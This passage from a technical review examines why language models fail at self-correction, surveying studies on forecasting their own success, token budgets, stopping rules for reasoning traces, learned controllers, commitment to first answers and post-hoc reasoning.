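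The enforced scores probably exaggerate how bad the forecasts are. A model told its limit might have found a shorter solution, and the recorded length comes from a single attempt. Both scores also use the advisory rule to calculate the random baseline, so part of the negative result reflects the stricter enforced rule. Even so, the models forecast badly on sets containing only problems they had previously solved, where enforced efficiency was negative in 66 of 71 cases.

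Extended reasoning improved accuracy but did not consistently improve the plans. It did help models recognise unanswerable questions. Across ten models, the average share of these questions left out of the plans rose from 26% without extended reasoning to 47% with it.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also summarise work by Barkan and colleagues, who found that models were systematically overconfident when predicting whether they would succeed at coding tasks. Neither larger size nor more reasoning consistently helped. Earlier research found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The two findings are compatible because a model can rank its likely successes fairly well and still expect too many of them.

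Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use such knowledge without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's total of correct answers. If the model has a usable sense of its own confidence, it should delegate questions it got wrong in an earlier test more often than questions it got right.

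Many models did this to a small extent. After Ackerman controlled for clues such as topic and question length, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When token probabilities were available, uncertainty in the earlier answer predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

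Almost all the models delegated more to a more accurate teammate, so they did respond to the value of delegating. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had been right every time. Ackerman suggests that later training may have made them reluctant to delegate. If so, this reluctance could make a model look insensitive to costs that it would otherwise take into account.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, is closer to revision. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and must give a different one without seeing the original. To control for changes caused by the new wording alone, a comparison prompt says the previous response was lost and asks the model to choose again. Some recent models succeeded more often than this comparison would predict, but the effect was modest, and several may have used strategies that did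 not depend on knowing their earlier answer.

### Training models to account for computation

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* trains a model using the reward described earlier, which includes a penalty for each token of reasoning. In each round, the model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question, then trains on those whose reward is at least the average for that question. The researchers compared this method with STaR, which uses a similar loop but selects reasoning only by whether the final answer is right.

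The tests of both methods covered science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions. Compared with STaR, the penalty reduced average token use by 23% for Llama 3.2 3B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was slightly higher for both models, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The stronger claim is that the models learned to adapt their reasoning to the question instead of just writing less. To test this, the researchers classed a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The 3B model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. For the 8B model, both figures were 36%, so it learned to write less overall but not to adapt to difficulty any better than under STaR. The standard chat versions of the two models wrote almost equally long answers to easy and hard questions, as we would expect if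 their training had not penalized length.

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to ration tokens across several problems. The model had to answer sets of three mathematics problems in a fixed order. Before each problem, it either predicted whether its solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512, or skipped the problem. It first learned these labels from examples, which marked problems it repeatedly failed as ones to skip. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for a right answer only if the predicted length was also correct, and the software cut off its output at 1,024 tokens.

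The table gives average scores out of three on papers with the hardest problem first. The last row shows results from training that rewarded only right answers and used no length predictions.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Length predictions and correctness | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Correctness only | 1.19 | 0.68 |

With 1,024 tokens, rewarding correctness alone worked slightly better. A hard limit already penalizes wasted tokens, since a model that runs out can't solve the remaining problems. The length predictions helped when the budget shrank to 512 tokens, a limit neither version was trained with.

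Much of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with rationing tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, the untrained model scored about 0.64 and the fully trained one about 1.13. The budget made little difference at that size, since each model scored about as well with 2,048. So most of the gain at 1,024 tokens probably came from solving problems better. The result at 512 tokens is better evidence of rationing, because the untrained model's score collapsed while the trained model's fell only slightly.

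The trained model predicted the length of its solutions correctly 87% to 92% of the time. This looks much better than the token forecasts in *TRIAGE*, but the task was easier, with only a few broad ranges to choose from. The model could also make a prediction come true by adjusting the length of its solution.

### From rationing to self-correction

These experiments show that many models handle explicit costs badly, but the results are only indirectly related to failed self-correction. In an exam, tokens spent on one question are unavailable for another, whereas in most self-correction experiments the model reviews a single answer and has no other questions to spend tokens on. A model could be poor at dividing a budget between questions and still be good at deciding whether to change an answer.

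Under the decision rule given earlier, a model that ignores only how much computation it uses wastes tokens on passes that still raise accuracy on average, unless it hits a limit, while a model that ignores harmful flips can lose accuracy. So the evidence from exams and token budgets could explain wasteful reasoning, but it can't by itself explain why GPT-4 or Llama 2 lost accuracy after reviewing their answers.

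The penalty experiments address the question more directly, since they concern the cost of being wrong. Moon's models responded to a line about the form of the reply but not to the penalty. Tao and colleagues' models revised less when told to change only clear errors, but they too may have been following the wording without weighing the risk.

A direct test would ask models to review the same first answers to the same questions under different scoring rules. For example, a model could earn 1 point for each recovery (correcting a wrong answer) and lose either 1 or 5 points, depending on the condition, for each harmful flip (changing a right answer to a wrong one). Separately, the experimenters would vary the penalty for each token of the review. They would record how long the model checked its answers, how often it changed them, and its recovery and harm rates. In some trials they would also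 tell the model the probability that the first answer was right, as Moon did, to distinguish not knowing how reliable an answer is from ignoring the penalties.

A model that weighed these costs would write shorter reviews when tokens were expensive and change fewer doubtful answers when harmful flips were penalized more heavily. If the model behaved the same way in every condition, it would be insensitive to cost in self-correction itself. To show that this insensitivity causes the failure, the experimenters would have to train the model to respond to the costs and find that its revisions lost fewer right answers while still correcting at least as many wrong ones.

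## Knowing when to stop

Even a model that weighed its costs correctly would need to recognize when another pass was no longer worthwhile. A reasoning model usually stops when it writes an end-of-thinking marker, a special token that separates its reasoning trace from the final answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the marker, and the trace ends when the software picks the marker. Training can make the marker more probable in sensible places, but no step in this process compares the benefit of continuing with its cost.

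Software can also cut a trace off at a token limit. In mathematics tests reported in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a limit of 4,096 tokens ended 44% of the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and a limit of 16,384 ended 11%. When a model revises its answer in new turns, experimenters often fix the number of rounds beforehand. Huang and colleagues, for example, used two. Other systems stop when a round leaves the answer unchanged. Token limits and fixed rounds restrict computation, but they are the same for easy and hard questions. Checking for an unchanged answer adapts to the question, but a repeated error can easily pass the check.

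### Why an unchanged answer may be wrong

When a model repeats an answer after being asked to check it, the repetition is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and, when asked to check, repeats 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it repeats 588 right answers and 360 wrong ones, so a repeated answer has a 62% chance of being right, barely more than before the check. If the model repeated only 30% of its wrong answers, the chance would be 83%.

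The same problem arises inside traces. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tests a rule that ends a trace when the model's intermediate answers agree. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule cut token use by 42% but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.3%. Many of the answers that had stopped changing were wrong, and further reasoning would have corrected some of them.

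*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses a more elaborate stopping rule. GPT-4 revises its answer, and after each revision the system computes an error score between 0 and 1. The score combines disagreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and its judgement of whether each step follows from the one before. Revision stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, when the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, or after three rounds. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version.

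A score that moves from 0.80 to 0.78 counts as converged under this test, even though both values suggest an error. Removing the test lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 76.7% on a benchmark of 440 tasks that Wu and colleagues generated with GPT-4, a difference of about 14 tasks. Removing only the ability to restore an earlier version lowered it by 2.7 points, so stopping at the right time may have contributed little. Wu and colleagues also report that the test reduced the "overshoot rate" from 17.5% to 8.2%. But this rate counts increases in the system's own error score, so it doesn't measure how often revision made a correct answer wrong.

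### Accuracy over repeated rounds

If the recovery rate r and the harm rate h stay fixed, the formula for one round also gives the accuracy after every later round:

Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − h)Aₜ + r(1 − Aₜ) = r + (1 − r − h)Aₜ

Accuracy stops changing at the break-even accuracy, A* = r/(r + h). Subtracting each side of the equation from A* gives the remaining gap:

A* − Aₜ = (1 − r − h)ᵗ (A* − A₀)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − r − h. The earlier worked example, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, had r = 0.350, h = 0.191 and a starting accuracy of 17.4%, so accuracy approaches 64.7% and each round leaves 45.9% of the gap. The last column of the table subtracts six points for the computation in each round.

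| Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Gain from the latest round | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | – | 17.4 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 54.7 | 11.7 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 62.6 | 2.5 | 38.6 |

At this price the model should stop after the second round, because the third adds less than it costs. The decision is close. If the harm rate were 14.2%, the low end of Zhang's interval, the third round would add 6.8 points and be worth running.

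Near the limit, accuracy barely changes even though the model keeps changing its answers. At 64.7% accuracy, each round would change about 12% of all answers from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right. A model that starts above the limit loses accuracy in every round, so the one in the earlier example that started at 90% would be at 70% after two rounds.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula. They call the limit an upper bound, although it's a lower bound for a model that starts above it. They tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight sets of questions. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. In these tests, the model saw only the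 question and its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible than in a conversation that accumulates earlier attempts and criticisms.

Even then, the average rates can change because questions differ. Suppose a model gets every question wrong at first and never spoils a right answer. In each round, it has a 70% chance of correcting each remaining error in half of the questions and no chance in the other half. Accuracy after the first round is 35%, so the fixed-rate formula predicts 57.8% after the second and 100% eventually. The actual figures are 45.5% and 50%, because the model corrects the easy errors first and the average recovery rate for the remaining errors is lower. Yang and colleagues begin with separate rates for each question but then treat the averages as constant, which they say their measurements support.

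Other experiments don't fit constant rates as well. In Rahmani and colleagues' tests, accuracy on open-ended questions sometimes rose for a round or two and then fell. Constant rates can produce that pattern only if r + h is greater than 1, which would mean the model was more likely to be right after a wrong answer than after a right one. A single round is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting the next one or two, but a poor one for predicting the limit.

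### Stopping a trace with hindsight

A reasoning model could stop at many points in its trace. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model could gain by stopping at the right sentence. They inserted the end-of-thinking marker at every sentence boundary in traces by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, had the model answer each time, and chose the best stopping point with hindsight. On AIME problems, stopping there corrected 61% of the failures and cut reasoning tokens by 44%. Across all their mathematics and tool-use tests, it raised accuracy by 8 points and cut reasoning tokens by 72%.

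A real stopping rule is unlikely to achieve gains this large, because the oracle needs only one good stopping point and can use the answer key to find it. Suppose a failed trace has 100 possible stopping points, each with an independent 2% chance of leading to the right answer. The oracle would find a right answer 87% of the time, while a rule that stopped at any one of those points would fail 98% of the time. Answers at neighbouring sentences are far from independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but a brief lucky answer still counts as a recovery for the oracle. The oracle also never ends a successful trace too soon.

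Some of the recovered answers may not have been in the trace, because a model can keep working on the problem after the marker, while it writes its final answer. When Song and colleagues made the same model skip its trace, it still solved 92.6% of GSM8K problems.

### A rule that watches the marker

The practical rule in *ThinkBrake* needs no answer key. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker, p_end, with that of the most probable other token, p_top. It ends the trace if

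log(p_top / p_end) ≤ τ

For the Qwen models, τ is 0.1, so the trace ends once the marker is about 90% as probable as the best alternative. If the alternative has a probability of 30% and the marker 28%, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.07 and the trace ends. If the marker has only 20%, the logarithm is 0.41 and the model continues. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and science tests.

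| Model | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7 | 79.7 | −26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.4 | −18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7 | 82.0 | −15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | −8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9 | 63.2 | −30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8 | 72.7 | −13.5% |

For four of the six models, the rule saved tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. None of them came close to the improvement that the oracle test had suggested was possible. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model in that test, lost the most accuracy. Its scores on the two AIME tests fell from 77.1% to 67.2% and from 76.2% to 62.8%. These are the problems on which the oracle had recovered most of the failures.

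The marker's probability is how likely the model is to end the trace at that point, and it can be high after a wrong answer that reads like a conclusion. Song and colleagues prove that their rule is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus to the marker's score at the end of every sentence. The rule therefore makes the model stop sooner without giving it any new information about whether the answer is right.

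### How often further reasoning loses a right answer

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* defines the decision more exactly, as a comparison at any point in a trace between the chance that the answer would be right if the model stopped now and the chance that it will be right if the model continues. Two traces may each have a 50% chance of ending with a right answer, while the first trace's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has a 25% chance. The model should stop the first trace and continue the second. A classifier trained to predict whether a trace will succeed can't make this choice, because it gives both traces the same score. Comparing the gain in accuracy from continuing with the cost of continuing gives the inequality stated earlier.

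To measure the gap, the experimenters found 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer, regardless of how the trace ended, and ran four new continuations from each. On average, 3.6% of continuations lost the right answer (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept it. At 12 points, the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, and the new continuations from those points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time. The losses therefore came mostly from a few problems on which the model was unstable.

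The experimenters also tried to mislead the model at 90 of the points by inserting a false correction into the trace, a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. A rule that stopped the model right after the false correction would have produced many wrong answers that the model would have corrected by continuing.

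Given these losses, a better stopping rule can gain little. The next table shows percent accuracy and average token count on traces set aside for testing, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Stopping rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full budget | 77.3 | 2,808 | 77.5 | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 1,713 | 80.0 | 1,836 |
| Vote among intermediate answers | 71.8 | 3,087 | 65.0 | 3,315 |
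| Stop when answers agree | 65.5 | 1,625 | 61.3 | 1,535 |

The oracle gained 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one, which is two traces in each case. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical rules raised accuracy while using fewer tokens in any of the 44 settings for the smaller model or the 21 for the larger.

The contrast with the oracle in *ThinkBrake* has several possible explanations. One oracle could stop only every 512 tokens and allowed 48 tokens for the answer, while the other could stop at any sentence. More stopping points give more chances to find a right answer, including by luck. The models and problems also differed. For models like these on mathematics, poor stopping probably accounts for much more of the wasted computation than of the wrong answers.

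Results for very long traces are less certain. When the limit was 16,384 tokens, traces still running improved by 7.9 points on average, with an interval from a 4.4-point loss to a 21.8-point gain. *When More Thinking Hurts* found its losses in this range, beyond about 7,000 tokens.

### Training against answer drift

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the term "answer drift" for traces in which the model states the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one. They detect it by searching for phrases such as "the answer is" and comparing each stated answer with the answer key. Their remedy, DASH, changes how reinforcement learning treats these traces.

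The paper applies DASH to GRPO, a common training method that samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. Suppose the right answer is 12 and an attempt states 12, confirms it, and then settles on 15. GRPO discourages the whole attempt, including the reasoning that found 12. DASH divides the attempt at the stated answers. It gives full credit to the part that led to the first 12 and less to the confirmation, and it penalises the part that led to 15, more heavily towards its end.

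Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias related to response length. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
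| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH improved accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, mostly by small amounts. Drift was most common on AIME 2025, yet adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy there by 2.8 points. The gains may therefore come from more precise credit for good reasoning as well as from less drift. DASH also didn't make the model stop sooner in general. Successful traces were longer with DASH than with GRPO alone, and they contained about twice as many contradictions that the model noticed and resolved.

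### Stopping after the first complete answer

Another approach is to end the trace when the model finishes its first full attempt. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning into three stages by ending traces at different lengths. When the trace ends very early, the model gives a short answer that is often wrong. When it ends later, the model compensates by doing more of the reasoning in its final answer, and accuracy rises. In the last stage, the final answer becomes short and accuracy levels off. The paper calls the start of this stage the reasoning completion point.

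The second stage supports the suspicion that an oracle can get credit for work the model does after the stop. Because the final answer gets longer, ending a trace early may also shorten the total output by less than it shortens the trace.

Wei and colleagues look for the completion point by tracking the rank of the end-of-thinking marker among possible next tokens. They stop the model's reasoning if the marker is in the top five, or if it has held a somewhat lower rank for several sentences, such as the top 50 for six in a row. They report using over 30% fewer tokens on AIME and a science test, with accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. However, the completion point only marks when the model has settled on an answer, which can still be wrong.

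How much this matters depends on how often a model corrects its first answer. Nova Spivack's *Why AI Systems Can’t Catch Their Own Mistakes* summarises *First Try Matters*, a 2025 study of this question by researchers at MiroMind AI and the National University of Singapore. According to Spivack, the researchers examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Most reflection confirmed that answer, right or wrong, and less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

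That 2% appears to be a share of all reflections, including those that followed right answers, so the recovery rate for wrong answers would be higher. If 90% of first answers were right, only 10% of reflections could have corrected an error, and 2% of the total would be a recovery rate of 20%. Stopping after the first plausible answer saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9%, so the later reasoning was mostly redundant but had some value.

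### Stopping too early

Ending the reasoning early can reduce accuracy far more on hard problems than on easier ones. When Song and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Thinking skip its reasoning trace, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, but by only 2.5 points on GSM8K. They also tested a method that blocks words such as "wait" and "hmm", which lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 12.5 points in all twelve combinations of six models and two AIME tests. Blocking these words may disturb the reasoning in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection only repeats the first answer.

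*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of failure in 33 models. The easy questions include converting a metre to centimetres, and the hard ones include puzzles and competition mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent for models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Easy, no trace | Easy, with trace | Hard, no trace | Hard, with trace |
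|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

On the easy questions, the traces used about 700 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 1,500 for the Qwen models, and raised scores by 1.4 to 4.8 points. On the hard questions, they raised scores by 22 to 37 points. Part of this contrast comes from the benchmark's design, because Aggarwal and colleagues selected most of the hard tasks on the basis that Qwen3-1.7B with a trace did much better on them than Qwen3-235B without one. They did not use Claude Sonnet 4 in that selection, and it still gained 26 points on the hard questions.

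Researchers also tried to reduce unnecessary reasoning with training rewards, prompts and systems that choose a reasoning mode for each question. These methods often improved results on one half of the benchmark and worsened them on the other. Making all of a model's reasoning shorter or longer can't fix a model that stops too early on some questions and too late on others.

A model can also abandon a promising approach too soon and spend the rest of a long trace on worse ones. Lee and colleagues found that explicit changes of approach were more than four times as common in failed traces as in successful ones. This doesn't show that the changes caused the failures, since hard problems could lead to both. Testing whether they did would require returning the model to the approach it abandoned and seeing whether it then succeeded.

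### Estimating how much work remains

A better rule would need a signal that changes with the problem. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to use a reasoning model's internal activity to predict how many tokens the reasoning model had left to write. When the prediction is low, their method lowers the probability of words that introduce further reflection. On six tests with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it used 16% to 39% fewer tokens without lowering accuracy on any test.

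Tu and colleagues treat the remaining length of a reasoning trace as a measure of difficulty, but it measures how long the model would continue, whether or not the extra reasoning helps. If a model habitually checks an easy answer ten times, the problem will look difficult until the model has nearly finished checking. The method can shorten the end of a trace, but it may miss habitual waste.

### A learned controller

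Wen and colleagues instead train a separate model to supervise the reasoning. Their controller, MetaCtrl, has 4 billion parameters and works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes until it reaches the end of a paragraph.
2. The controller reads the question and the trace so far.
3. It chooses to let the model continue, ask for more concise reasoning, tell it to skip inessential steps, or tell it to conclude.
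4. Unless the choice is to continue, the software adds a short instruction to the trace.
5. The reasoning model resumes, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer.

MetaCtrl can intervene many times, whereas the gate described earlier decides only once whether to revise a finished answer. MetaCtrl learns from several attempts at each training problem. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a right answer gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other right attempts. For example, if three right attempts take 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

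The bonus implicitly penalizes computation. A short attempt that earns the full bonus has a higher expected reward than a long attempt that is certain to be right, as long as the short attempt's chance of being right is above 80%. Doubling the bonus lowers that threshold to 67%. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 30.7%, compared with 50.0% without the controller.

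With the standard bonus, the results look much better. The table gives averages over four mathematics and science tests.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 59.0 | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3 | 62.1 | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 70.5 | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 74.1 | −53.7% |

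The controller learned only from the first of these models, so the savings on the other three are good evidence that it also works on new models. The token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues report that the whole system also answers faster.

The accuracy gains are less certain. MetaCtrl raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 88.0%, but the model alone scored 92.0% in Tu and colleagues' tests and 93.8% in Song and colleagues'. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, MetaCtrl raised accuracy from 32.8% to 42.4%, while Song and colleagues measured 48.0% without any controller. MetaCtrl may have made up for an unfavourable setup, such as a tight token limit, instead of improving on the model's best performance. On AIME 2024, the gain from 50.0% to 56.7% is two problems out of 30, and all four alternative reward settings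 lowered accuracy.

Only a small share of the controller's instructions told the model to stop, too. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it let the model continue 77.2% of the time and told it to conclude 5.0% of the time. On the easiest, those figures were 65.8% and 15.0%. Before training, the controller had usually asked for more concise reasoning on the hardest problems. Wen and colleagues also tried five larger general-purpose models as controllers, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.2, without training them for the role. All five lowered accuracy on MATH-500, and several often cut reasoning short on difficult problems.

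## Commitment to a first answer and invented justification

A model can stop at the right time only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Confabulation would distort that estimate by making a wrong answer look well supported.

### What confabulation means

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients with memory disorders who unknowingly fill the gaps with false accounts. Psychologists also use it for the reasons healthy people give for their own behaviour. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right, and only 12% picked the pair on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned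 position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead report whatever cause seems plausible. Language models may do something similar. But the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study explained their choices after making them, whereas a model often writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning may have produced the answer. We need evidence that something else produced the answer before we can call the reasoning a confabulation.

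A false statement in a model's reasoning isn't enough to show that the justification was invented. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle and reasons correctly from that date to a wrong answer, the justification is mistaken but not invented, since the wrong date did produce the answer.

### From early commitment to a failed check

Confabulation would prevent self-correction through the following steps:

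1. The model settles on an answer before working through the problem.
2. It writes reasoning that supports the answer.
3. The reasoning joins the text that the model reads from then on.
4. When the model checks the answer, it treats the reasoning as evidence.

The third step needs little testing, because a model computes each token from all the text before it. Some systems delete the reasoning trace between turns, but any explanation in the visible answer remains. The other three steps are open questions.

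Two simpler processes could produce much the same behavior. One is anchoring, in which the answer influences the check but the justification does not. The other is snowballing, in which an early mistake causes errors in later steps even though the model had not settled on an answer. Accuracy fell sharply after Silver and colleagues planted errors, which showed that snowballing can be very damaging.

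### Sticking with a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied commitment to a first answer when a model writes no reasoning. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. It replied only with "My answer is" and a letter. In a second turn, the researchers either left this reply visible or replaced the letter with "xx".

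The second turn also contained advice from a fictitious second language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its letter blanked out too, and it came with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of conditions.

They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two letters, after scaling those probabilities to fit its actual accuracy. The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer and how far its final confidence in the first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above or below the level Bayes' rule would give.

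| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

(The figure of about 12% follows from the averages.)

The first row is the clearest evidence of choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an answer because one has already given it. Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information, but it raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on average and stopped it from ever changing that answer. An increase of this size can affect the decision to revise. In the earlier worked example, another pass was worthwhile if the answer had less than about a 90% chance of being right. A model that raised its estimate from 75% to 96% would stop, and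 would miss a pass that added about 6 percentage points to its chance of being right.

When Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma was therefore influenced by its own answer but, on average, not by the other model's. We would expect the reverse from a good reasoner, because a model's own earlier answer contains nothing that it couldn't work out again, while another model's answer might.

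Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. To check that Gemma was not just copying, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its reply with the wrong number. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was still using the question and could reject an obvious mistake. Another possibility was that the model favoured its answer only because the prompt contained that answer but not the facts. The researchers tested this by inventing 400 cities and putting their latitudes in the prompt, and the bias was about as large as before.

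GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. But Gemma's replies contained no justification, so the experiment shows that commitment can raise a model's confidence without confabulation. It doesn't show whether the bias makes final answers worse. Because the temperature was 1, some of the changes made with the answer hidden were random, and preventing random changes does no harm on average.

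### Overreacting to disagreement

Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. Suppose it puts the chance that its first answer is right at 75%, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the chance should fall to

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 56%

so the model should keep its answer. With the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it at about 27%, and it would switch. With the answer visible, the ratio was 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Agreeing advice had nearly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.1.

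On a question with two options, a model should switch answers only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The next table compares that threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
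| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking because the prompt stated that 50% was random chance. Gemma often responded to uninformative advice by abandoning answers it had good reason to keep.

The two tendencies have opposite effects on revision. Choice-supportive bias makes a model change too few answers, so it could explain persistent errors but not the changes from right to wrong answers that lowered accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Overreaction to disagreement could explain those changes if the model treats a request to review its answer as a hint that the answer is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues did not test such a request. They only told the model that it could change its answer if it wanted to.

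Removing the bias does not guarantee better corrections either, since the models in Tao and colleagues' tests got worse or barely improved even when told that each answer came from another annotator.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) looked inside five small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models for answers before the models had written any reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of some objects follows from a description.

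For each model and task, the researchers trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its internal activity at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a question the model would answer "yes" above one it would answer "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also took 50 replies with right answers and altered the reasoning in two tests. In one, they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 edited it to point to the wrong answer without stating it. The table gives averages over the five models, and every column except the probe score is in percent.

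| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 | 7.2 | 68.0 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
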